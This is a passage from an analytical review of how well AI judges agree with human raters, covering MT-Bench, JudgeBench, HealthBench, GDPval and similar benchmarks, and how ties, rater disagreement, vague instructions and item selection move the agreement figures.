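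Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and with plain prompts none passed their test on MT-Bench. GPT-4o did at least as well as the held-out rater on 77% of items, on average, but beat none of the three raters in the sample. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was worse than a person, because the sample had 120 items with about two raters each, so the "remaining raters" were usually a single person. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent raters make the test harder to pass. A judge that passes may also be somewhat worse than the expert it replaces, because the test includes an allowance for this.

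The test also requires the same people to rate all the items, which large crowdsourced datasets rarely provide. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's rating, and measures how the panel's alpha changes. By default, the judge passes if the data show that it increases disagreement by less than 10%. In trials of 18 models on 20 datasets, judges passed in 35% of the combinations tested, or 47% when each judge used its best prompt. In many of the cases where judges passed, adding the judge raised the panel's agreement, as the derivation predicts for a judge that follows the majority.

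*Judge's Verdict* instead tests whether a judge's agreement with people resembles that of another person. Judges and three trained raters scored 1,994 answers against reference answers, and the raters reached an average kappa of 0.80 with each other. The test subtracts the average human–human kappa from the judge's average kappa with the raters, then divides by the standard deviation of the human–human kappas. A result between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like", and anything higher as "super-consistent". Of the 54 judges, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent.

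The boundary between these categories is fragile. Three raters form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from three numbers. The human average also varied slightly with the judge under test. As a result, GPT-4.5 counted as human-like with a kappa of 0.806, while a smaller model, Bagel-34B, counted as super-consistent with 0.804. Widening the human-like range to 1.5 standard deviations would leave the super-consistent category empty.

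*Judge's Verdict* suggests that super-consistent judges may be either more reliable than people or too simple in their judgments. A judge can also be super-consistent just by following the majority. Moving closer to the majority verdict could make a judge less "human-like" under the paper's test, but would improve its result on the alternative annotator test. Neither test measures whether the majority is right.

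### When several ratings are defensible

The derivation treats each verdict as the one answer the rater believes is right, but a rater may find two answers acceptable and choose one only because the form requires it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). It can arise when an item lacks context or when a term such as "toxic" has no precise definition.

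Suppose 70% of raters call a comment toxic and 30% do not. The two groups may hold firm, opposite views. Alternatively, 40% of raters may accept only "toxic", while the other 60% would accept either label and choose at random. Half of that 60% would then say "toxic", which again gives 70% overall. In both cases, human–human agreement is 58% and the upper limit on a judge's agreement with raters is 70%. But in the second case, every rater would accept a judge's verdict of "toxic", including the 30% who chose the other label.

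Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot distinguish such cases unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem reasonable. They prefer adding an option such as "maybe" and explaining exactly when to use it. Otherwise, they recommend asking raters to mark every rating they consider defensible. MT-Bench similarly let raters choose a tie, but its headline figure excluded ties.

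Allowing for more than one acceptable rating can change which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight models on 11 rating tasks. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small came second to last. When the researchers allowed for multiple acceptable ratings, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. The datasets did not record which ratings people would have accepted, so the researchers simulated that information using a range of assumptions based on how the models themselves behaved. The 30% figure shows how large the error from relying on forced choices could be, but does not measure how large it usually is.

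Vague instructions can cause disagreement too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The three authors and 13 models followed the same instructions to label 100 texts per study. On one task, the alpha among the humans was only about 0.27, but it rose to 0.64 after they added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the human raters, though two small models did worse with the longer instructions. Since the texts had not changed, the original limit came partly from the instructions.

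The same study also shows that a model can easily appear to outperform people when a task is unclear. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, the average alpha between people was 0.61, and all but the oldest model had an alpha with people between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the average alpha between people was 0.28, and the same models had alphas with people between 0.29 and 0.44. This fits the derivation, in which a judge gains nothing from following the majority when people are unanimous.

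Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a disagreement between a model and a person shouldn't automatically count as the model's mistake, and their evidence supports this. However, higher agreement isn't always an improvement. They note that a rule assigning every unclear text to one category would make labels more consistent but possibly less accurate.

### Noise and differences in values

People may also disagree because they want different things. Suppose that, on a set of questions, 60% of verdicts favour a short answer and 40% a long one. Every rater may be wavering, choosing the short answer 60% of the time. Or 60% of raters may always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. Human–human agreement is the same either way, but other results differ:

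| | Every rater wavers | Two groups with fixed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 52% | 52% |
| Agreement of one rater with their own earlier verdict | 52% | 100% |
| Best judge that gives everyone the same verdict | 60% | 60% |
| Best judge that knows each rater's preferences | 60% | 100% |

If every rater wavers between verdicts, the disagreement is noise, and no judge can exceed 60% agreement. If the raters form two groups that consistently disagree, the 60% limit applies only to a judge that must give everyone the same verdict. Such a judge reaches the limit by always agreeing with the larger group and never with the smaller one, and you can't tell this from its agreement rate.

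Asking the same people to repeat their judgments can separate the two explanations, but few studies do this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on stored information about the participant and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants repeated some of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated 74% of the preferences they had originally called strong and 59% of those they had called slight.

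If each person has a usual preference and departs from it at random, the earlier formula applies here. Solving q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68 gives q = 0.8, so even a judge that always predicted each person's usual preference would agree with a single verdict at most 80% of the time. The sample is too small for a precise estimate because the 68% has a margin of error of at least 11 points either way. The gap between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance. The researchers still tested their models only on strong preferences, which probably raised the agreement those models could reach, as dropping ties does.

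People may be more consistent when they have explicit criteria. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) asked five experts to rate an AI system's answers on four criteria, such as completeness. Five of the 35 questions were repeats, and on these the experts gave the same rating 82% of the time. Their average weighted kappa was 0.69 with their own earlier ratings and 0.59 with other experts' ratings. If the gap is real, some of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between the experts, but five repeated questions are too few to be sure.

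Raters can keep disagreeing for reasons other than their values. One of the criteria was whether the system had stayed within its intended role. Across 30 answers, one expert marked a single answer as falling short of that role, while another marked 13. Granqvist and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different readings of the scoring guide, which clearer instructions might resolve. When raters disagree because some prefer blunt answers and others gentle ones, clearer instructions would not settle which is better and could only tell raters to set their preference aside.

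When raters fall into known groups, a separate limit for each group is more informative than one for everybody. Omar and colleagues warn that a judge can pass their test while failing to match a smaller group of raters, and they offer a version that runs within each group. This version requires knowing which group each rater belongs to, and many datasets don't record who gave each label.

A limit based on noise can be badly misleading, as the two panels that rated the SummEval summaries show. Narayanan calculated that the inconsistency within each panel would allow a correlation of up to about 0.91 for the crowdworkers and between 0.85 and 0.98 for the experts, depending on the criterion. By that standard, both sets of labels looked like good targets, even though the judge's correlation with the crowd was close to zero.

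Letting raters see one another's scores can also change the limit. Narayanan notes that SummEval reported an alpha of 0.41 among the experts in the first round and 0.71 in the second, after they had seen each other's scores. The rise may partly reflect corrected mistakes and partly deference to colleagues. A limit calculated from the second round would be considerably higher than one calculated from the first, even though the experts and summaries were the same.

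## Newer judges tested on the same human labels

On MT-Bench, judges released in 2026 agree with people barely more often than judges released in 2024. The best evidence comes from Norman and colleagues, who ran 21 judges on three sets of fixed human labels in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 verdicts. The judges were released between April 2024 and March 2026. All of them judged the same answers and were compared with the same labels, so differences between older and newer judges can't be due to the items or the raters.

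MT-Bench's labels record preferences and JudgeBench's record correctness. RewardBench, the third set, contains 2,981 pairs in which one answer is marked in advance as the better one. The table follows three developers' models across releases:

| Judge | Released | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, kappa | RewardBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
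| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 83.0% | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 82.9% | 0.447 | 0.603 | 0.830 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 84.3% | 0.440 | 0.633 | 0.886 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 85.1% | 0.484 | 0.782 | 0.871 |

Over 22 months, OpenAI's main models gained 0.4 percentage points on MT-Bench, while their kappa on JudgeBench nearly doubled. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest raw agreement of all 21 judges on MT-Bench, less than two points above GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa on JudgeBench, 0.875, and chose the correct answer 95.6% of the time. GPT-4o was correct 66.7% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

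Across the full group, average scores also rose much less on MT-Bench than on JudgeBench. The four judges from 2024 averaged 82.1% on MT-Bench, the nine from 2025 averaged 83.1%, and the eight from 2026 averaged 83.5%. On JudgeBench the averages were 66.6%, 78.5% and 86.1%. The mix of large and small models differs between years, but that affects both benchmarks equally.

Norman and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If a fifth of the MT-Bench labels are ties, about 1,900 items remain, and each judge's raw agreement rate has a margin of error of nearly two percentage points. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is well within that margin. Gemini's rise in kappa, from 0.447 to 0.511, is probably real.

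The ranking of judges also depends heavily on the kind of label. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from December 2024, agreed with people on 84.1% of MT-Bench items, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise the correct answer, Llama 3.3 70B was right 66.4% of the time and GPT-5.4 was right 81.2% of the time.

### GPT-4's 85% under the 2026 procedure

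GPT-4 scored 85% on MT-Bench in 2023, the same as the best judge of 2026, but the two scores were measured differently, so the series isn't necessarily flat. Zheng and colleagues left out verdicts that changed when they swapped the answers. Norman and colleagues measured agreement with a single verdict per item, so their sample includes verdicts that depend on the order of the answers, which will match the rater about half the time.

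The 2023 percentages allow a rough conversion. On the first turn, GPT-4 and the rater picked the same winner in 54% of comparisons and opposite winners in 10%. Raters called a tie in about 21% of their votes. That leaves about 15% of comparisons in which the rater picked a winner but GPT-4's verdict was recorded as a tie. GPT-4 called some of those ties itself, and the others were reversals recorded as ties.

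LlamaIndex, a software developer, tested GPT-4 on the same human labels in *Benchmarking LLM Evaluators On The MT-Bench Human Judgement LabelledPairwiseEvaluatorDataset* and counted ties and reversals separately. In 1,204 comparisons, GPT-4 called 103 ties and reversed itself 100 times. If the split was also about even in 2023, GPT-4 would have scored about 81% when shown each pair only once. It would have scored about 74% if a tie counts as an error whenever the rater picked a winner, as Norman and colleagues' definition implies.

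Both figures are below GPT-4o's 83.2%. Agreement on MT-Bench therefore probably rose between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and levelled off from 2024, although the published rates suggest a small fall between the two models. The estimate is rough because LlamaIndex used its own prompt. The newer judges may also have had slightly easier labels. The 2026 study has 2,391 items, close to the 2,400 comparisons in MT-Bench, so each comparison probably has one label, and about a third of those labels would combine several votes.

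LlamaIndex's results also show how much the scoring rule alone can change an agreement rate. In that test, GPT-4's agreement without ties was 77%, eight points lower than in the original paper, while GPT-3.5 and an early Gemini model both scored 79%. LlamaIndex pooled repeated votes and excluded the judge's ties, but it kept comparisons on which people were evenly split and counted either choice as a miss. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 because 393 of its verdicts reversed and were excluded. Across all 1,204 comparisons, GPT-4 picked the answer people preferred in 771 and GPT-3.5 in 534.

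### Why kappa is so far below raw agreement

Raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points across the 21 judges. Norman and colleagues attribute the large gap to MT-Bench's three balanced verdicts, but a third verdict lowers the agreement expected by chance, which should make the gap smaller.

The gap that chance would produce follows from the definition of kappa:

p_o − κ = p_e (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e)

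With two balanced verdicts, p_e is one half and the gap equals the judge's error rate. With three, the gap is half the error rate. The averages in the study's appendix make it possible to test this on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Average raw agreement | Gap expected from chance | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 91% | 9 points | 10 points |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 21 points | 24 points |
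| MT-Bench | 83% | 8 points (three verdicts) or 17 (two) | 39 points |

Chance accounts for nearly all of the gap on the two benchmarks whose labels contain no ties, but less than half of it on MT-Bench. For chance alone to lower 85% to 0.48, p_e would have to be 0.71, so the judge and the raters would each have to choose the same one of the two positions about 82% of the time.

Ties can supply the rest. Suppose that raters call a tie on 21% of items, that the judge never does, and that the raw rate leaves those items out while kappa includes them. A judge with 85% raw agreement then matches the label on 0.79 × 0.85, or about 67%, of all items. Chance agreement is about 0.395, so:

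κ = (0.672 − 0.395) / (1 − 0.395) ≈ 0.46

The same calculation gives 0.43 for GPT-4o and 0.38 for GPT-5.4-mini, close to the reported values of 0.45 and 0.38. The study doesn't specify which items enter its kappa, so this remains an inference. The calculation assumes that a judge almost never calls a tie, which is plausible, since GPT-4.1 did so in only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025).

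Agreement between human raters shows a gap of the same size when only the treatment of ties changes. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five raters compared the same 120 pairs of answers. Their alpha was 0.47 with ties counted, and their average kappa was 0.68 on the pairs where both raters chose a winner. In 63% of their disagreements, one rater called a tie and the other chose a winner.

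Kappa can legitimately be calculated with or without ties, depending on the use. Including ties makes it better at detecting progress, because a judge gets credit for recognising them. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had never called a tie, its raw agreement rate would imply a kappa of 0.46, but its actual kappa was 0.51. The same comparison gives a much smaller difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the newer model's gain probably comes from calling ties more accurately, which the headline percentage omits.

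### Other fixed sets of labels

*Judge's Verdict*, in which judges gave answers full, partial or no credit, offers a longer series from one developer. These are the kappas with human raters for OpenAI's main models in order of release, compared with 0.80 between the raters themselves:

| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.723 | 0.728 | 0.806 | 0.792 | 0.720 |

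Agreement rose in early 2025 and then fell back to its GPT-4 level. With 1,994 items, the drop is too large to be noise. GPT-5-chat may have used a different threshold for partial credit, but that can't explain the whole drop, because the correlation with human scores also fell, from 0.874 for GPT-4.5 to 0.809. A constant difference in strictness would not change that correlation.

Agreement with the human labels fell with almost every release of Meta's models. Llama 3 70B had a kappa of 0.811, Llama 3.1 70B had 0.798 and Llama 3.3 70B had 0.786. The two Llama 4 models had 0.768 and 0.712. Newer general-purpose models evidently do not always agree more closely with humans, even when the task is to compare an answer with a reference.

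He and colleagues also tested three models from 2026 on their software engineering datasets. The table gives alphas with the pooled human label, and the earlier best judge is GPT-4-turbo for code descriptions, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability:

| Task and criterion | Earlier best judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code description, content adequacy (Java) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
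| Code description, content adequacy (Python) | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Code description, conciseness (Java) | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Code description, conciseness (Python) | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Code description, fluency (Java) | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Code description, fluency (Python) | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit message, "What" | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
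| Commit message, "Why" | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Code readability | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Claude Opus 4.8 beat the earlier judge in four of the nine comparisons, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat it in two. All three did better than the earlier judge at judging whether a commit message described what had changed, but worse at judging whether it explained why, and much worse at judging the conciseness of Java descriptions.

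The comparison somewhat favours the older judges. The original studies chose each one as the best of several models, and sometimes of several prompts, on these same labels, so part of their lead is probably luck. He and colleagues also gave the new models the prompts that had worked best for the old ones, and a prompt tuned for Claude Opus 4.8 might have raised its scores. Still, if agreement simply followed general ability, the new models should have overcome this handicap after two years of progress on many other tasks.

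The newer models again had no consistent lead in a smaller test by Granqvist and colleagues, who compared four judges with the majority vote of their experts on answers about drug discovery. GPT-5 agreed least with the experts on every criterion, even though Llama 3.1 70B is a year older. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well enough that the researchers chose it for the rest of their evaluation.

Agreement is lowest on a task where the human label shows whether a reply changed someone's mind. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models then played the original poster and decided, one reply at a time, whether the reply had changed their view.

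Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half of the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement is 50%, and these kappas correspond to raw agreement of 54% and 59%. The newest model had the highest agreement, but only by five percentage points over a much smaller and older one. No one knows how high a judge could score, because each label records one person's reaction to one reply, and nobody has measured how well other people would predict that reaction. An unmarked reply may also have helped change the poster's mind later in the discussion.

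### Testing explanations for the flat rate

Disagreement among raters could explain the flat rate on MT-Bench. With ties dropped, the upper limit on agreement is between 81% and 89%, and the best judge reaches 85.1%. The judges' scores are also close together, as they would be near a limit. All 21 have kappas between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench, whereas kappas on JudgeBench range from 0.271 to 0.875. Norman and colleagues describe this as a ceiling effect, which is consistent with their data.

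The same explanation fails for the software engineering labels. Three raters gave identical conciseness scores to 380 of the Java descriptions. On those items the limit on alpha should be close to 1, even if some of the matches were due to chance, but GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.50 and the 2026 models had alphas between −0.06 and 0.25. For content adequacy, where 305 descriptions had identical scores, GPT-4-turbo reached 0.63 and the newer models 0.58 to 0.68.

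*LLMAdBench* (2026) also shows large models agreeing with human labels less than a judge can. People compared pairs of chatbot answers that contained advertising, and eight large models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the same pairs. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model that the researchers had trained on human preferences, agreed with people more than the majority vote of all eight did. The labels therefore contained patterns that a small model could learn from examples but that the large models did not apply on their own. Similarly, Vicuna-13B came close to GPT-4 as a judge in 2023 after training on Arena votes.

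Part of the problem with MT-Bench is that all its answers come from six models of 2023, and any competent judge can see that GPT-4 wrote better answers than LLaMA-13B. A better judge would have its best chance to stand out on close comparisons, but dropping ties removes many of those. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties in Chatbot Arena become more common as two models get closer in quality, with a median tie rate of 21% among nearly equal pairs. The slightly clearer rise in kappa, which seems to include ties, fits this explanation, though its yearly averages only went from 0.43 to 0.46.

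Norman and colleagues also turned off or limited the built-in reasoning of most newer models, so that all judges would work under similar conditions. GPT-5.4 ran without reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was limited to 128 reasoning tokens, or roughly a hundred words. They warn that their results may not hold with reasoning on. But the newer models improved enormously on JudgeBench under the same restrictions, so the restrictions can't have prevented progress in general.

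According to the study's table of settings, GPT-oss 120B and MiniMax M2.7 ran without their reasoning suppressed, so their results hint at what reasoning would add. By kappa they ranked 12th and 17th on MT-Bench, but 6th and 5th on JudgeBench. If reasoning was responsible, it helped them find the correct answer much more than it helped them match people's preferences. Results from other data are consistent with this. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5 with reasoning on matched the majority of three experts on 75.3% of 100 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.44. That was the best result of the judges tested there, but the kappa was no higher than those on MT-Bench. The tasks are too different for a closer comparison.

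Newer judges may have been trained on the MT-Bench human labels, which LMSYS published in July 2023, before any of the 21 judges was released. Memorising the labels would raise agreement, so it can't by itself explain why agreement stayed flat. But it could hide a fall if newer judges had memorised more of the labels and otherwise agreed less with people.

However, memorisation is unlikely to have had a strong effect on these results. The ChangeMyView labels have been public since at least 2016, and no model matched more than 59% of them. The labels in *Judge's Verdict* became public only with the paper, after the judges it tested had been released, so memorisation cannot explain the rises and falls in that series.

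Agreement is lower on newly collected votes, but this is weak evidence that memorisation inflated the older figures, because the answers being compared differ from those in MT-Bench and may be harder to tell apart. In *DSArena* (2026), three judges from late 2026 agreed with people on 66% to 67% of 500 comparisons between data analyses by AI agents. On the Arena votes in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, GPT-4.1 and the voter picked the same winner in 68% of the cases where both picked one.

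The remaining possibility is that judges have moved away from the preferences recorded in the older labels. This would explain results that the upper limit cannot, such as the drop on Java descriptions whose conciseness all the raters agreed about. A model with higher standards for concise writing would be consistently stricter than people, which lowers alpha even when the model ranks the descriptions in much the same order. He and colleagues' summary score, on which random scoring gets 0, was between −0.32 and −0.42 for the three new models on this criterion and 0.29 for GPT-4-turbo. The new models' scores were therefore further from people's than random scores would be, but with the same prompt, all three did better than random on Python descriptions. A general rise in strictness would have affected both languages, so it can only be part of the explanation.

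Current judges weigh things differently from people. Granqvist and colleagues observed that the judge applied the exact wording of the criteria, while the experts considered how useful an answer would be in practice. In *DSArena*, people chose the faster analysis in 37% of comparisons and the judges in 31%. People also leaned toward visual clarity, while the judges gave more weight to statistical justification. Chen and colleagues found that models agreed much more with one another than with people. All these observations come from a single point in time, so they show that judges and people differ but not that the difference has grown.

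A flat agreement rate on MT-Bench could therefore mean that judges have reached the limit set by the raters' disagreement. It could also mean that judges have become more discerning while their preferences drifted from those of graduate students in 2023. New human votes on the same answers could help distinguish these explanations, but the studies that test newer judges on MT-Bench reuse the original votes.

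## How the choice of tasks and answers moves the rate

An agreement rate can change by 20 points or more while the judge and the raters stay the same, because some answers are much easier to compare than others. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues calculated GPT-4's agreement with people separately for each pair of models, leaving out ties. Agreement was about 70% for the most closely matched models and nearly 100% for the most unequal ones.

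A judge that always picked the more popular model, without reading the answers, would show much of this rise. It would match 95% of the votes when they split 95 to 5, but only half when the models are evenly matched. GPT-4's 70% agreement on close pairs is therefore better evidence of skill than its near-perfect agreement on unequal ones.

### The mix of close and unequal pairs

Suppose a judge agrees with people on 70% of close pairs and 95% of unequal pairs. If c is the share of pairs that are close:

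agreement rate = 0.70c + 0.95(1 − c)

| Close pairs | Unequal pairs | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 50% | 82.5% | 0.65 |
| 80% | 20% | 75% | 0.50 |

The last column assumes that both verdicts are equally common, which makes kappa twice the agreement rate minus one. Correcting for chance doesn't remove the effect of the mix.

A change in the mix can also hide progress. A newer judge might agree with people on 75% of close pairs and 97% of unequal ones, beating the older judge on both. If researchers tested it on a set with 80% close pairs, it would score 79%. The older judge scored 90% on a set with 20% close pairs, so the newer one would appear much worse.

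MT-Bench contained many unequal pairs. Nine of its 15 pairings put GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Claude against one of three weaker open models. When GPT-4 scored answers individually, its own averaged 8.99 out of 10 and LLaMA-13B's averaged 2.61. Leading models are now much closer together. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on professional tasks and found average scores of only 69% to 73%. A study that compared only such models would probably report lower agreement than the 2023 MT-Bench study did, even with a better judge.

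Harder items lower the agreement between people too. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), two people and an automated grader marked answers to questions about long chat histories. On a random sample, the first person agreed with the automated grader on 92.9% of answers and with the second person on 92.7%. On the full set, which added about 20 requests from outside that sample, the rates were 86.6% and 85.8%. The published counts imply that both rates were below 60% on the added requests alone. The human–human rate fell at least as much as the human–grader rate, so the drop does not by itself show that the grader got worse.

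### Keeping the items that judges or raters agree on

Some datasets leave out difficult items on purpose. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, needed pairs of better and worse grammar corrections to train a scoring model. They had three AI judges compare the corrections in each pair, and kept only the pairs where all three preferred the same correction.

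Four people then compared 50 of the kept pairs and 50 discarded pairs, on which the judges had split two to one. Ryu and colleagues counted a verdict as the human consensus when at least three of the four gave it.

| | Kept pairs | Discarded pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People reached a consensus | 31 of 50 (62%) | 19 of 50 (38%) |
| AI label matched the consensus | 24 of 31 (77.4%) | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |
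| Agreement between two people | 49.7% | 41.7% |

Across both groups, the AI labels matched the human consensus on 35 of 50 pairs, or 70%. Reporting only the kept pairs raises that to 77%. Requiring a human consensus also excludes 19 of the kept pairs. With so few pairs, the difference in agreement between the kept pairs (77.4%) and the others (57.9%) could be due to chance, but the difference in how often people reached a consensus is statistically significant. Pairs on which AI judges are unanimous therefore seem to be easier for people as well.

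The same three judges also compared corrections from SEEDA, an existing set with human verdicts. Each judge agreed with people on 75.5% to 80.5% of pairs, and their majority vote agreed on 79.0%. Agreement was 83.1% on the pairs where all three judges gave the same verdict. A unanimous verdict is also the majority verdict, so the four-point gain over the majority vote came entirely from dropping the pairs on which the judges disagreed.

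Filtering by human agreement can have an even stronger effect. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected three to five ratings of each pair of answers, on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". They kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart. The remaining ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.89, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more than small ones.

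Keeping only the three most similar of five votes can produce perfect agreement from random choices. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three of them always make the same choice. The effect in HelpSteer3-Preference must be smaller, because raters had six degrees of preference and some pairs had only three ratings. Wang and colleagues credit careful recruitment and quality control as well as the filter, but the 0.89 doesn't separate their contributions.

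Researchers can also make comparisons easier before judging begins, by choosing answers that differ. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, collected answers to each prompt from 65 models, the largest of which had over 400 times as many parameters as the smallest. They sorted the answers into five clusters by similarity and took one from each. On 300 pairs of these answers, three PhD students agreed with one another 77% to 80% of the time, and six AI judges agreed with the students 74% to 90% of the time. Jin and colleagues note that human agreement in earlier work was usually 60% to 75%. They conclude that the AI labels are reliable, but some of the high agreement probably comes from choosing answers that differed.

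The choice of answers can also lower the agreement rate. *SteuerLLM* (2026) checked an AI grader on German tax law exams using a sample that favoured statements to which the grader had given partial credit. This is a good way to find problems, but the resulting rate probably understates agreement on the whole exam, because plainly right and plainly wrong answers are easier to grade.

### Agreement on expert tasks

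Since 2025, several groups have measured agreement on professional work. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had professionals from 44 occupations compare AI models' work with a human expert's. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) covers the grading of business case studies, and *RECITE* (2026) covers revisions to clinical trial eligibility rules. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a set of health conversations, records whether physicians thought a chatbot's answer met a written criterion. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares a newer open model, Gemma-4-31B, with those physicians. Singh and colleagues had experts check files such as spreadsheets and reports against lists of requirements.

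| Source | Measure | AI judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues, October 2025 | Agreement, with half credit if only one calls a tie | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *MeditronFO*, May 2026 | Macro F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, July 2026 | Scores within ten points | 40% | 46.7% |
| *RECITE*, October 2026 | Weighted kappa, 0–4 scale | 0.694 | 0.531 to 0.823 |
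| Singh and colleagues, November 2026 | Agreement on pass or fail | 96.2% | 99.8% |

The GDPval figures can't extend the MT-Bench series, because the measure, tasks, raters and judge all changed. Only the change in measure is easy to correct for. GDPval scores a preference for the model's work as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human's work as 0, and agreement is one minus the difference between two scores. By that rule, GPT-4's first-turn agreement with raters on MT-Bench would be 78%: 54% for the same winner, 12% for shared ties and half of the 24% in which only one of the two called a tie. Agreement between two raters would be 75%. Both are still higher than the GDPval figures, so the scoring rule isn't the only reason agreement on GDPval is lower.

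Another likely reason is that the work in GDPval is harder to compare. Professionals took over an hour per comparison, while MT-Bench raters took about a minute per vote. Patwardhan and colleagues found that both agreement rates were highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from an expert's. Agreement on GDPval could therefore fall as models improve, even if the grader stays the same. The figures also leave out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader often couldn't handle them, which may have raised its agreement rate.

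#### HealthBench

HealthBench uses macro F1 because raw agreement would be misleading. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, which implies raw agreement of about 77.5%. But the physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with them almost as often as they agreed with each other.

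F1 for a verdict is twice the number of cases on which both sides gave it, divided by the sum of the number of times each side gave it. As *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, macro F1 averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met" with equal weight. A judge that always answered "met" would score 0.87 on the first and 0 on the second, averaging about 0.44. Two typical physicians would both say "met" on about 66% of cases and both say "not met" on about 12%. Their F1 scores would be about 0.85 and 0.51, averaging 0.68, which is close to the 0.672 in the table. Reading 0.68 as an agreement rate would understate how often physicians agree by almost ten points.

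GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original grader, had a macro F1 of 0.709, slightly above the 0.698 of Gemma-4-31B, a newer model. Newer judges similarly did no better on MT-Bench, although a result from one open model is weak evidence about the best models of 2026. Both HealthBench graders scored higher than the physicians, who scored 0.672. The order was reversed on the 52 cases that *JHealthBench-L* (2026) shares with HealthBench's physician labels, where the physicians scored 0.728 and automated graders scored 0.667 to 0.674. That sample is small and the graders may be different, so this doesn't overturn the result on the full set.

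The choice of health questions also affects how often physicians agree. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the question was ambiguous or lacked information, and on 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. When the medical evidence was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%. Including only clear, complete questions in a benchmark could therefore raise agreement among physicians from about 72% to 87%.

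#### Checklists for professional work

The high agreement in *MKA* comes largely from the form of the task. Singh and colleagues used GDPval's formula, which for pass-or-fail verdicts is the ordinary agreement rate. Agreement between the AI judge and human raters rose from 65.7% in GDPval to 96.2% in *MKA*, but human–human agreement also rose, from 70.8% to 99.8%. The experts who wrote *MKA*'s checklists had already decided what a good answer must contain, often down to the correct value and the allowed margin of error. Raters only had to check whether the file met each requirement, and all three gave the same verdict on 99.7% of checks.

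Singh and colleagues attribute the near-unanimous agreement to these objective criteria. They also limited the comparison to the more important criteria and removed some redundant passes. They warn that the rate may differ for minor formatting checks.

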